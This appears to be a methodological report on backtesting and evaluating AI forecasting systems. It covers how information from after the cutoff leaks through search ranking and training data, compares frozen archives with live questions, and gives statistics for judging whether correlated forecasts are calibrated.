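A packet of search results can reflect events after the cutoff date even if every page in it contains only text from before that date. For example, two articles from 2019 might discuss the same bank, one warning that it will fail and the other praising its management. If the bank fails in 2021, people may link to the warning and forget the other article. A search limited to 2019 may then list the warning first, because the search engine still uses its present-day ranking. Forecasters that use this engine would all read the warning and agree that the bank was likely to fail. Someone who searched in 2019 might have found both articles or neither.

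Paleka and colleagues looked for signs of later information in date-limited search results. A search for "jan 6", limited to before 2020, returned mainly results about US politics, although the date became politically famous only with the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. The top result had the wrong date and contained later information, and the second was an article on how the Electoral College works. A search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known during the COVID-19 pandemic. The top five results for "Yamal", limited to the first half of 2022, included a Barcelona fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, who was then 14.

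The misdated pages, including the one about the Nobel prize, prove that date filters fail. The other examples only suggest that later events affected the ranking. The institute and the young footballer already existed, and their pages might have ranked highly at the time for ordinary reasons. Paleka and colleagues also compared searches for two dates. A search for "October 7", limited to before 2022, returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although Hamas did not attack Israel on that date until 2023. A search for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, returned no mention of the battle. This makes it less likely that the engine just ranks military history highly, but it is only one comparison. Proving that later events affected the ranking would require rankings saved before those events.

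A content filter can't remove leakage that comes from search ranking, because the pages themselves contain no later facts. Storing pages in a frozen archive doesn't help either if a present-day search engine still ranks them. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word matching or with an older model, though the results may be less relevant.

An analyst can estimate the effect by ranking the same clean pages twice, once with the search engine and once with word matching, and running each forecaster on the top ten from each list. If the engine's list produces more accurate forecasts, its ranking may reflect later events, or the engine may just be better at finding relevant pages. Repeating the comparison on live questions separates the two explanations, because later events can't have influenced the ranking. A much larger advantage in the backtest than on similar live questions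 suggests that the backtest ranking reflects later events.

### A procedure for finding leaks

The analyst should start by scanning the stored packets, including sidebars, captions, link titles and any summaries, for events, figures and office-holders from after the cutoff date. The scan has to distinguish reports of what happened from schedules and general descriptions, because a page can mention a later date without containing later information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a filter that rejected a page on the weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025, although the page only described a typical June. A second model flagged a page on the conflict in Ethiopia because of a link titled with a date three days after the cutoff, but the text contained no later information.

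In that backtest, the second model checked all the saved search results and flagged only 1.5% of those the forecaster had read. But the flagged results affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, or 18%, so analysts should report leakage per question as well as per page. No person confirmed the model's verdicts. In Ma and colleagues' audit, a model flagged 137 of 10,000 results that had passed their filters. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 that the model had not flagged.

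Whether to give the scanning model the answer depends on its task. The answer helps it detect indirect leaks in an audit after the forecasts are made. But if the model chooses which pages a forecaster may read, having the answer might lead it to reject legitimate pages that point to the right outcome. Ma and colleagues give their filter only the search result and the cutoff date.

Sudden near-certainty is another sign that a search may have returned information from after the cutoff date. The analyst can list the forecasts that moved from the middle of the range to above 95% or below 5% after one search, and compare each with the market price on the cutoff date. Some of these jumps will be legitimate, for example after an official announcement that traders had missed. But suppose the market stood at about 50% on ten unrelated questions, and a forecaster was nearly certain and right on all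 ten. If the prices were reasonable, someone with only information public by the cutoff date would manage this about once in 1,000 attempts.

The analyst then reruns each forecaster with the suspect pages replaced by clean pages of similar length. In the merger example, if the forecasts return to about 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the July page produced the agreement. If they stay near 0.98, another page may contain the same fact, or the outcome may already be in the models' training data.

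Finally, the analyst compares the backtest with live questions that have similar subjects, time to resolution and difficulty, using market prices to check the difficulty. If two forecasters typically differ by 3 points in the backtest and by 12 on live questions, leakage is a likely cause. Higher agreement and accuracy on older questions within the backtest are another warning sign, because older questions have more pages that leak information from after the cutoff date.

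### What is left after discarding pages

Discarding every leaking page reduces leakage, but the remaining packet may not represent what was available on the cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues describe an article that pointed to the wrong outcome until its publisher later corrected it. The original version would have misled forecasters at the time, but the filter removes the article because of the correction, so the forecasters look more accurate than they would have been.

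Filtering out articles that reveal the outcome can also bias forecasters away from it. Suppose ten articles discuss a possible strike, and five call it likely and five unlikely. The strike happens, and editors add the news to four of the five articles that called it likely. The filter removes those four, which leaves one article that calls the strike likely and five that call it unlikely. All the forecasters receive these six articles, and they may agree on a low probability that the original ten would not have supported.

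Filters also remove a lot of useful material. Ma and colleagues' filter kept only 40% to 43% of the search results in the comparison of four models. Its instructions were to reject anything tied to a date after the cutoff, including scheduled events and speculation, which a forecaster could have read about at the time. It also made clear mistakes, such as rejecting a page from September 2025 as too recent for a question about Hugo Award nominations with a cutoff in April 2026.

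The loss of good sources may also explain why clean pages didn't help in El Lahib and colleagues' test, where the score was 0.242 with them and 0.244 with no pages. The missile database, for example, would have been a valuable source in 2021, but the filter excludes it because it was updated later. Where possible, the analyst should replace a leaking page with a copy saved before the cutoff date. Otherwise, the analyst can at least use the filter's logged decisions to see which forecasts rest on little evidence.

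### When the model already knows the outcome

A model can know the outcome without finding it in a search if its training data included later news. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model whose training data ends after the question resolves may recall the answer instead of forecasting it. Models from different developers may also agree because they learned the same outcome in training, and changing the packets won't remove that agreement.

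Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work reliably. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because models can't judge which of their knowledge is too recent. The training cutoffs that developers state aren't fully reliable either. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 for the date of Joe Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping that year. It said it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They don't treat this as proof that the model had seen later news, because the press was already discussing a possible meeting in October and the model could have guessed the date. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as its developer doesn't later add news to its instructions.

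To separate the two kinds of leakage, the analyst needs a control run without retrieval. In El Lahib and colleagues' test, the model scored 0.244 without any pages, about the same as always saying 50%, so there is little sign that it remembered the outcomes. Adding a run with only clean pages makes the comparison more informative. For an event that happened, typical patterns would be:

| Question only | Clean pages | All pages | Possible explanation |
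|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.98 | A leaking page supplied the answer |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | The model remembers the outcome, or the question is easy |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.98 | The scan missed a leak, the clean pages contain strong evidence, or they reminded the model of the outcome |

In the last case, the analyst can give the clean pages to a model released before the cutoff date. If its forecast also rises to about 0.97, the pages are the likely cause. If it stays near 0.50, the first model may have remembered the outcome, or the older model may be worse at using the evidence.

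Reading the model's explanations can't replace these runs. An explanation that mentions a later event reveals a leak, but a model can also use memorized information without mentioning it.

The question itself can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster being asked, in a 2025 backtest, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows the question has already resolved can deduce that the answer is no. The wording of a question can reveal the answer too. The group trained a small language model from 2021 on four-choice questions that other researchers had generated from later news reports. The model had no documents to read and was too old to know the outcomes, but it reached an accuracy of up to 80% on questions it had not seen, against 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, where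 guessing gives 50%, its accuracy was only 55% and 59%. A high score without retrieval may therefore come from the wording of the questions, which is the same for every forecaster.

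## Choosing between frozen archives and live questions

Researchers can reliably keep the outcome out of a forecaster's search results in two ways. They can use a frozen archive, which is a collection of pages saved before the event and not changed afterwards, or they can ask live questions, whose outcomes no page can report yet. An ordinary search with a date limit is much less safe. El Lahib and colleagues found that date-limited Google searches returned a page revealing the answer for 41% of questions.

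Neither frozen archives nor live questions make forecasters independent. A frozen archive gives them all the same pool of evidence, and if its builders missed an important article, no forecaster can find it. Live questions let each forecaster search freely, but many use the same search services and read the same day's news.

### Bench to the Future

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, has published three editions of a frozen archive. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, which has hundreds of resolved questions, each with tens of thousands of stored pages. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 and an average of about 10,100 pages per question.

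FutureSearch's own research agents choose the pages in its archive. According to the company's *Backtesting with LLMs*, they look for everything they can find about a question at the time of the forecast, typically collecting 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses. A forecaster that later searches for something those agents didn't look for may find nothing on it, so the archive can make forecasters' evidence more alike than it would be on the open web.

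The archive's search tool, RetroSearch, also depends on the present-day web. FutureSearch explains that each query first goes to a live Google search. RetroSearch then removes any page it has no stored copy of, writes new excerpts from the stored text, and returns the rest in Google's format. The text is old, but Google's current ranking determines the order of the results, so later events can still affect it. RetroSearch also misses stored pages that Google no longer returns. Wang and colleagues add that the same query can give different results in different runs.

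Forecasters that share this archive can still disagree widely. Liptay and colleagues averaged the forecasts of four agents, and the average had a Brier score of 0.125. The four agents listed beside it (two runs of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of GPT-5.4) had a mean individual score of 0.138. If these are the four they averaged, the identity used earlier implies that two agents typically differed by about 19 percentage points.

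Agents sometimes agree even when they read different pages. Liptay and colleagues asked whether Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and waste bill by the end of 2025. One run of Opus 4.6 made 17 searches about the bill's number and procedure, and gave it a 30% chance of passing. Another run found that Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, which gave the government a reason to pass the bill, but gave only 35%. Both runs relied on the bill's long history of delays. FutureSearch's strongest forecaster gave 70% because of the summit, and the bill passed 12 days before the summit opened. The two Opus runs probably agreed because they used the same model, since only one of them had found the connection to the summit.

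The archive also allows a comparison between models that do their own research and models that all receive the same research summaries:

| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, supplied summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the most accurate when it did its own research, but Gemini was the most accurate with the supplied summaries. Much of Opus's lead therefore came from finding better evidence, a skill that a test cannot measure when it supplies the evidence.

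A frozen archive stops being a valid test once models have learned about the period it covers. On the October 2025 questions, Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, seemed to use knowledge of later events. The third edition has 2,386 questions with forecast dates in late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5 has a training cutoff of May 2026. FutureSearch checked this model in several ways and found no sign that it knew the outcomes. For example, there was no question on which Opus 5 was nearly certain and right while every other model disagreed. That check would miss an outcome that several models had learned.

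### Hindcast's Reddit archive

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from 20 forums, dating from January 2024 to January 2026. Each item has an exact creation time, and the search tools return only items created before the forecast date. The questions come from resolved Polymarket markets, and the market price at the time of each forecast serves as a human reference forecast.

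The forecast date is the day before the market closes, or 31 January 2026 if that is earlier. Many markets closed after the archive ended, so the median gap between forecast and close is 23 days. Nine models forecast 216 markets, five times each, with and without the archive:

| Model | Brier score without archive | Brier score with archive | Accuracy without archive | Accuracy with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
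| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.218 | 60.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.261 | 0.213 | 55.8% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 | 58.7% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.375 | 0.292 | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 | 66.1% | 60.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.297 | 0.262 | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.281 | 0.242 | 52.9% | 56.8% |

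The archive improved the Brier score of every model except R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Three models scored better than a constant 50% forecast without it, and six did with it. Llama-3.1-8B's Brier score improved even though its accuracy fell, because the archive moved its wrong forecasts closer to 50%. Forecasters can therefore move closer together just because they have all become less certain.

These improvements may be larger than retrieval would give on ordinary questions. Ye and colleagues first had a model search the archive for evidence on both sides of each market, and kept only markets with strong coverage. The model had access to the outcome and counted explicit evidence for the correct side as strong, so markets where Reddit posts favored the wrong side were probably less likely to enter the test. Qwen3-32B judged the coverage and also had the largest percentage improvement in the test.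 This selection could let the outcome influence the results even if the forecasters saw no text from after the cutoff date.

The votes and replies on Reddit posts could also leak information from after the forecast date. The archive excludes items with a score below 5 and posts with fewer than three comments, but a new post has neither votes nor replies, so the counts must have been taken later. If they were taken after the forecast date, a post that correctly predicted an event might be in the archive because people upvoted it afterwards. The effect is probably small here, because most forecast dates are at the very end of the archive.

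Reddit also misled several models in the same way. For each topic, Ye and colleagues counted the forecasts across eight models that the archive corrected and subtracted those it made wrong. The result was +16 for sports, +12 for awards and −31 for entertainment. Nearly all the entertainment markets asked whether a particular song would reach number one that week. Most songs don't, and models without the archive usually predicted that. With the archive, they found fans' excitement about each new song and treated it as evidence of success. Keeping out later information does not prevent this kind of shared blind spot, an error that several forecasters make because they lack or misread the same thing.

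### News archives and the date of an article

Common Crawl, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages, also runs a continuous crawl of news sites. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses its monthly snapshots instead of date-limited search because the snapshots don't change. Researchers who cut this collection at a forecast date can use either the publisher's date or the time the crawler saved the page.

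Suppose a newspaper publishes an article about a planned merger on 3 March and rewrites it on 10 March, after the deal closes, without changing the date. A crawler saves the page on 12 March. An archive limited to articles dated 5 March or earlier would include the rewritten version, which reveals the outcome. Limiting the archive to pages crawled by 5 March would exclude that version.

Lu and Zhang chose crawl time because the publishers' dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. They checked 10,000 retrieved articles, and the crawler had saved all of them before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues also filtered their archive by crawl time. It holds about 20.1 million saved news pages in English and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before the forecast date. Unlike RetroSearch, it ranks pages by word matching, using statistics from the archive alone, so later events cannot affect the order.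 *AlphaBet* (2026) describes an archive that uses the publisher's publication or modification date, or crawl time if that date is missing. This keeps more articles but depends on publishers to record their changes.

Filtering by crawl time excludes articles that were public by the cutoff date but crawled later. *Infini-News* (2026), which analyses the same collection, reports that the delay between publication and crawling varies. The collection also lacks paywalled articles, and its monthly volume has fallen noticeably since mid-2023, when many publishers began to block the crawler. If only a paywalled newspaper reports that a merger is in trouble, every forecaster using the archive will miss the report and may be too confident that the deal will close.

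Some backtests rely on a commercial news service instead. *CruxBench* (2026) uses AskNews on the grounds that the service's publication dates are reliable. Most of Metaculus's own bots also use AskNews, so switching from this backtest to a live tournament might not change the forecasters' sources.

### Safeguards around a live search engine

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy searched the present-day web and added four safeguards:

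1. The search engine's date filter removes pages with a later date.
2. A language model checks the remaining results and removes those that contain later information.
3. Data tools return only values up to the forecast date. Without this limit, a forecaster that had to predict a share price could simply look it up.
4. The system blocks the web addresses of the sources that resolve the questions.

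Murphy also chose models whose stated training cutoffs fall before the forecast dates. The audit described earlier still flagged 1.5% of the results that passed the safeguards.

Wang and colleagues measured the errors of their page filter by reviewing 3,087 pages twice, once with low and once with high reasoning effort. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of pages. In 14 cases, or 0.5%, the low-effort review passed a page that the high-effort review judged to contain later information. If such pages were spread evenly, a forecaster that read 20 filtered pages per question would read at least one on about 10% of questions. The high-effort review may also have missed some pages with later information.

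A filter's mistakes affect every forecaster that uses it. If it wrongly removes the best article on a question, all of them lose that article. Wang and colleagues give their filter neither the question nor the answer, to avoid favouring either outcome. They contrast it with the filter in Agentic Time Machine, another backtest, which is given the answer. That filter withheld a legitimate prediction of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because it matched the outcome.

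### Choosing the forecast date

Wang and colleagues use the same forecast date for all their questions, so no model gains an advantage from access to later news. But a single story can then affect many questions. A ceasefire rumour on 30 June, for example, could move forecasts about oil prices, sanctions and an election. The models might seem to agree independently on dozens of questions when their forecasts had all shifted because of the same rumour.

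A news story that is later withdrawn can also create agreement on a single question. Suppose four forecasters estimate the chance that a health minister will leave office by 30 September. On 2 June, a newspaper reports that the minister has offered to resign. The next day, the prime minister's office denies it and the newspaper withdraws the story.

| Forecast date | A | B | C | D | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
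| 26 May | 12% | 25% | 18% | 33% | 21 points |
| 2 June | 74% | 78% | 76% | 80% | 6 points |
| 9 June | 14% | 28% | 17% | 35% | 21 points |

An analyst who collected forecasts only on 2 June would conclude that the four agreed closely. A week later they no longer did, so the agreement almost certainly came from the withdrawn story. If the minister had confirmed the offer instead, the forecasts might have stayed close together. They would still have relied on the same evidence, though that evidence would have lasted.

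The analyst should therefore use at least three forecast dates per question, about a week apart, and choose them before looking at the news. Dates too close together can fall within the same news story. In Halawi and colleagues' schedule, the first two dates for a 70-day question are only about three days apart. The analyst should calculate the gaps between forecasts separately for each date, because an average over all dates could hide agreement that occurs on only one date.

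Some archives make it easier than others to use several forecast dates. An archive filtered by crawl time can be used for any date it covers, although crawl delays can obscure when short-lived stories appeared. The newspaper report of 2 June might enter the archive only on 5 June, after the denial. *AlphaBet*'s searchable collection grows with each scheduled forecast date. Bench to the Future collects its pages for a particular moment, so a second forecast date may need a second collection.

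Ye and colleagues tested two models at four dates in each market: 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way from opening to resolution. The average results hardly changed. For instance, Qwen3-8B's accuracy with the archive was 61.0% at the first date and 63.4% at the last. But individual forecasts can move a great deal while the average over many markets stays the same, so stable averages don't rule out temporary agreement.

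### Rules for live questions

Live tournaments differ in how much they restrict timing and search. Metaculus's bot tournaments keep each question open for about 90 minutes and hide the bots' forecasts from one another during that time. The short window prevents a bot from gaining an advantage by waiting for news, and hiding the forecasts prevents direct copying. But the window also means that each question effectively has a single forecast date, and developers can still choose the same search service.

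In the sample that Murphy used, half of ForecastBench's questions came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which publish the crowd's forecasts. The three leading systems that Murphy studied all used search and included the crowd's forecast in their prompts. Their agreement on market questions may therefore come from that shared forecast. The other half of the questions asked about data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and had no crowd forecast. One of these questions can resolve several times, for example after 7, 30 and 90 days. Murphy's 200 data questions produced 591 outcomes, but all the forecasts for one question start from the same day's information, so the extra outcomes don't add tests of independent research.

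Wang and colleagues classify FutureX, another live benchmark, as allowing open research, and ForecastBench as allowing it only in part. They also note that FutureX doesn't measure calibration, or whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This makes FutureX less useful to an analyst who wants to compare probabilities.

The main disadvantage of live questions is that scores arrive slowly. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that a run through its archive takes hours and costs about $2,000, while a tournament takes months and has only a few hundred questions. On 1,810 archive questions, the company's forecaster led the best single model by 0.010, with an uncertainty of about ±0.003. With 300 questions, the uncertainty would be about ±0.007, and a lead slightly smaller than 0.010 could be due to chance. The company still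 treats live tournaments as the final test, because repeatedly adjusting a system to one archive can make it work well only there.

Measuring agreement on live questions takes much less time, because the analyst can compare forecasts without waiting for the outcome. The analyst can run several forecasters today, compare their packets and probabilities tomorrow, and repeat the comparison a week later. If the analyst saves every packet, they can later serve as a small frozen archive for the crossed design described earlier.

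### Which set-up to use

| Purpose | Best set-up | Forecast dates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring accuracy | A large frozen archive during development, then live questions as the final test | One common date for ranking systems, with later rounds to check the ranking | Archives expire, and live scores take weeks or months |
| Comparing models on fixed evidence | Stored packets, with the models' own search turned off | The same date for every packet on a question | Differences in research skill disappear |
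| Testing independence of research | Live questions, with each forecaster using its own search, other forecasts hidden and all packets saved | At least three per question, about a week apart | Forecasters may still use the same search service or read the same original reports |

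## Judging agreement after the questions resolve

Once a question resolves, the analyst knows whether the event happened, but not whether 80% was a good forecast. A well-judged forecast can favour the wrong outcome and score worse than a badly researched one. On the Nvidia question mentioned earlier, the bot that had the wrong market value got a better Brier score (0.001) than the Pros (0.52), although Metaculus considers the Pros' analysis clearly superior.

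The analyst therefore has to judge separately whether a forecast was reasonable and whether the forecasts were calibrated. A forecast is reasonable if it follows from the evidence the forecaster had, and the best way to check this is to give that evidence to a skilled reader who doesn't know the outcome. Calibration depends on how often the predicted events happen, so the analyst can test it only on a set of questions.

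Four forecasters' 80% forecasts may have been reasonable even if one agency report misled them about a rate cut. But if the same agency misleads them on many questions, their forecasts will fail the calibration test, and it will no longer be reasonable to trust the agency.

### Fifty agreed forecasts

Suppose ten forecasters all give 80% on each of 50 questions. If 80% is right, about 40 of the events should happen, but only 30 do. For independent questions, the standard deviation of the number of events is:

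√(50 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 2.83

The shortfall of 10 is 3.5 standard deviations. If every event had an 80% chance, 30 or fewer would happen in only about one set in 1,000. The forecasters agreed closely on a number that was probably much too high.

The sample size here is 50 because all ten forecasters predicted the same 50 outcomes. An analyst who counted their 500 forecasts separately would mistakenly find a shortfall of 100 events from an expected 400, or 11 standard deviations.

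Forecasters rarely agree exactly, so the analyst needs a rule for what counts as agreement, such as a range of at most 5 percentage points, and should set it before the questions resolve. For the questions that meet it, the expected number of events is the sum of the average forecasts f, and the variance is the sum of f(1 − f). High and low forecasts need separate counts because their errors can cancel in the total, as when events given 80% happen 70% of the time and events given 20% happen 30% of the time.

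A set of 50 questions can reliably reveal only large errors. If events given an 80% chance really happened 70% of the time, a test that required the observed frequency to be at least two standard deviations below 80% would miss the error in more than half of all sets of 50 questions. With 200 questions, it would detect the error about nine times in ten.

Resolved questions can also show whether close agreement among forecasters justifies more confidence in their average. The analyst can take questions with an average forecast near 80% and compare how often the events happened when the forecasters were within 5 points of each other with how often they happened when the forecasters were 30 points apart. If the two rates are equal, close agreement was no reason for extra confidence. With 100 questions in each group, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points could easily be chance.

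Recorded outcomes can be wrong too. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), three AI agents resolved each of 1,499 questions and disagreed on 131. Voting settles these disagreements, but it can't catch mistakes that all the agents make. The hardest questions included those where the agents had to confirm that a little-reported event had not happened. If the resolving agents rely on the same mistaken article as the forecasters, they will record the forecasters' shared answer as correct. A person should check a sample of outcomes against the original source, including some on which the agents agreed.

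### One news story behind many questions

The figure of 3.5 standard deviations assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose that 20 of the 50 depend on whether a ceasefire holds, such as questions about oil prices, shipping and a planned summit. All ten forecasters read the same report that the ceasefire was secure, but it collapsed:

| Questions | Number | Events expected | Events that happened |
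|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on the ceasefire | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| Unrelated to it and to each other | 30 | 24 | 25 |

The forecasts on the 30 unrelated questions look calibrated. The whole shortfall comes from the ceasefire's collapse, which could have happened even if 80% was a good estimate of the chance that it would hold.

The variance of the number of events shows how much this matters:

variance = p(1 − p) × [n + r × Σ m(m − 1)]

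Here p is the common forecast, n the number of questions, m the number of questions in each story, and r the correlation between the outcomes of two questions in the same story. If r is 0.5 for the ceasefire questions, the variance is 0.16 × (50 + 0.5 × 20 × 19) = 38.4. The standard deviation rises from 2.8 to 6.2, so the shortfall is only 1.6 standard deviations.

Before the questions resolve, the analyst should group those whose answers could all change because of a single event or report. Grouping by subject is not enough, because a ceasefire can affect questions filed under economics, energy and diplomacy. Once the questions have resolved, the analyst can leave out one group at a time and recalculate the result. If the shortfall disappears when one group is left out, the questions mostly tested the forecasters' judgement of that event or report.

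Tournament organisers take similar precautions. In early 2025, Metaculus hand-picked the questions for its Pros to cover diverse themes and avoid correlated outcomes. In spring 2026, it gave some bot-only questions less weight for the same reason. Without the weights, the top ten bots would have been the same, but eighth and tenth place would have been swapped.

Question counts can greatly overstate the number of independent tests. The dataset in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* contains 72,136 yes-or-no markets, but they come from 1,367 events, or about 53 markets per event. Different events can also depend on the same outcome. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025, many of which depended on the presidential election. A forecaster that assumed one candidate would win could score extremely well or extremely badly.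 Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that the election is still uncertain on only one of those dates.

### Choosing the next test

After removing questions with leaked answers and grouping the rest by story, the analyst can combine the calibration result with the measured overlap in evidence:

| Evidence | Agreed forecasts | What the analyst may conclude | Next test |
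|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Calibrated | The common evidence was reliable on these questions, and the forecasters used it well. Their agreement is not independent confirmation. | Have each forecaster research new questions separately, without the common source, and see whether they still agree. |
| Shared | Not calibrated | The common evidence was misleading, or the forecasters misread it in the same way. | Give the same packets to unrelated models and skilled people. If they make the same error, suspect the evidence. |
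| Separate | Calibrated | The result supports sound analysis, but a common model bias may still exist. | Check each subject separately, then test unrelated models in another period. |
| Separate | Not calibrated | The models or prompts probably share a bias, or every search missed the same thing. | Run the models without retrieval. If the bias disappears, look for important evidence missing from every packet. |

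"Calibrated" here means only that the test found no error, and a test with few stories will miss many errors.

The most encouraging result is that models that researched separately agree and are well calibrated, but they can still share a bias. Suppose they give 80% to each of 25 political events and 25 economic events, and 15 of the political events and all 25 of the economic events happen. The total is the expected 40, even though the models were too confident about politics and not confident enough about economics. A shared bias towards the status quo can also go unnoticed in a quiet period and then cause many errors at once in a crisis.

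Accurate models from different companies may still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI models that judge other systems' work. The errors of the ten judges in their main set had an average correlation of 0.21, and the dependence was stronger among accurate frontier models, including those from different providers. This is a reason to include other kinds of forecaster in the test, such as skilled people, as well as more frontier models, although the study covered judging rather than forecasting.

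The bots in an early Metaculus tournament appear to have shared a bias. *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) reports that the median forecast of nine leading bots was too high in the third quarter of 2024. Events to which it gave about 29% happened 12% of the time. Medians can hide disagreement among the bots, and it is unclear how much their research overlapped. But the three models that Spiro tested without search were also biased towards Yes. Events to which they gave about 50% typically happened less than half the time, so this bias can arise without shared articles.

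Developers can correct such a bias without improving the research. Liptay notes that a simple adjustment could lower a forecast of 30% to 20%. The bot that led the next quarter's tournament, pgodzinai, told its models that they had been overconfident in the past and that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes. Its forecasts were well calibrated, perhaps partly because of these instructions, but the bot still distinguished poorly between events that happened and events that didn't. Its average forecast was 26 points higher for events that happened, compared with 44 points higher for the Pros. Metaculus attributes the Pros' greater accuracy to this difference rather than to better calibration.

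A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything specific about the questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, each asking whether a different cardinal will become pope. A forecaster that gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one of the 100 is elected. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. Its calibration is worse, since one in five of its 10% forecasts comes true, but it is more useful and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099). If ten forecasters all give every cardinal 1%, their agreement is calibrated, but they may know nothing about the candidates. The analyst should therefore report Brier scores and the difference in average forecasts alongside calibration.

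### Tracing a shared error

If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 events an 80% chance, about 10 won't happen, so one bad miss doesn't prove an error. Looking only at the worst misses can also mislead. Metaculus lists the five questions on which the bot pgodzinai did worst relative to the Pros. The bot gave each event at most a 23% chance, and all five happened. Metaculus calculates that this would occur less than once in 1,000 times if the forecasts were right. But that probability applies to five questions chosen before they resolved, and these were chosen afterward as the worst of about a hundred. The list can help find mistakes, but confirming a pattern requires other questions.

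To trace a possible shared error, the analyst looks for the claim that most of the forecasters treated as decisive, then reruns the forecasters without it, as described earlier. If the forecasts barely change, the claim did not cause the error.

The analyst then checks whether forecasters that didn't see the claim did better on that question and on others where similar claims appeared. Those forecasters may be more skilled, so the fairest comparison runs the same model with and without the claim. A single question can show that the claim moved the forecasts, but not that relying on such claims is generally a mistake.

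Finally, the analyst looks for contrary evidence in copies of pages saved before the cutoff date. If none was public, the forecast may have been reasonable. If contrary evidence was public but absent from every packet, the forecasters share a search problem. If it was in the packets and they dismissed it, the problem is how they weigh evidence. The analyst should judge how strong the evidence looked at the time, because almost any outcome has a few articles that seem to predict it afterwards.

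In the Gaganyaan launch case from Wang and colleagues' backtest, described earlier, two models gave a social-media rumour about a ground-station window more weight than newer official guidance, which suggests a problem with how they weighed evidence. Four of the eight models did clearly better with the news archive alone, but the two search routes also differed in the other pages they returned, so confirming the cause would require removing only the claim about the window.

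A Federal Reserve decision shows how hard it can be to draw a conclusion from one outcome. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* backtest of an AI system on Fed interest rate decisions. A week before the September 2025 meeting, the system's explanation cited Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices. The system put the chance of a cut below 90%, while the market was in the low 90s. Good Judgment's Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, stayed at 100%, and the Fed cut rates.

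The AI system's forecast was close to the market's, and the explanation suggests why. The Superforecasters did better on this question, but one rate cut can't show that the AI system was too cautious. If the true chance was 92%, a forecast of 100% would still have scored best 92% of the time. Good Judgment says the Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on Fed decisions, which would be stronger evidence. However, the company sells their forecasts, and it doesn't say which evidence made them more confident in September.

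Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) provides more recent cases to trace. It publishes explanations from three AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, beside expert and Metaculus forecasts, and readers can filter the questions by whether they have resolved. Mantic's forecasts date from 16 June and FutureSearch's from 7 to 27 July, so a report from early July could have influenced FutureSearch but not Mantic. These dates help the analyst find forecasters that could not have seen a claim, but any difference in accuracy may come from other news in the intervening weeks. The explanations also don't include the full packets.

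### Bots and professionals in spring 2026

Comparing AI forecasters with people who research differently can reveal mistakes that the AI forecasters have in common. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the median forecasts of ten leading bots and ten Pros on 99 questions, using an average for numeric questions. It chose the bots by their results on other questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's probability is the one it gave to the outcome that occurred:

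head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

The bot team averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A score of −1.25 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the Pros did, such as 79% instead of 80%. The interval includes zero, so the result doesn't establish which team was better or prove that they were equally good. A year earlier, the bots had averaged −20.03.

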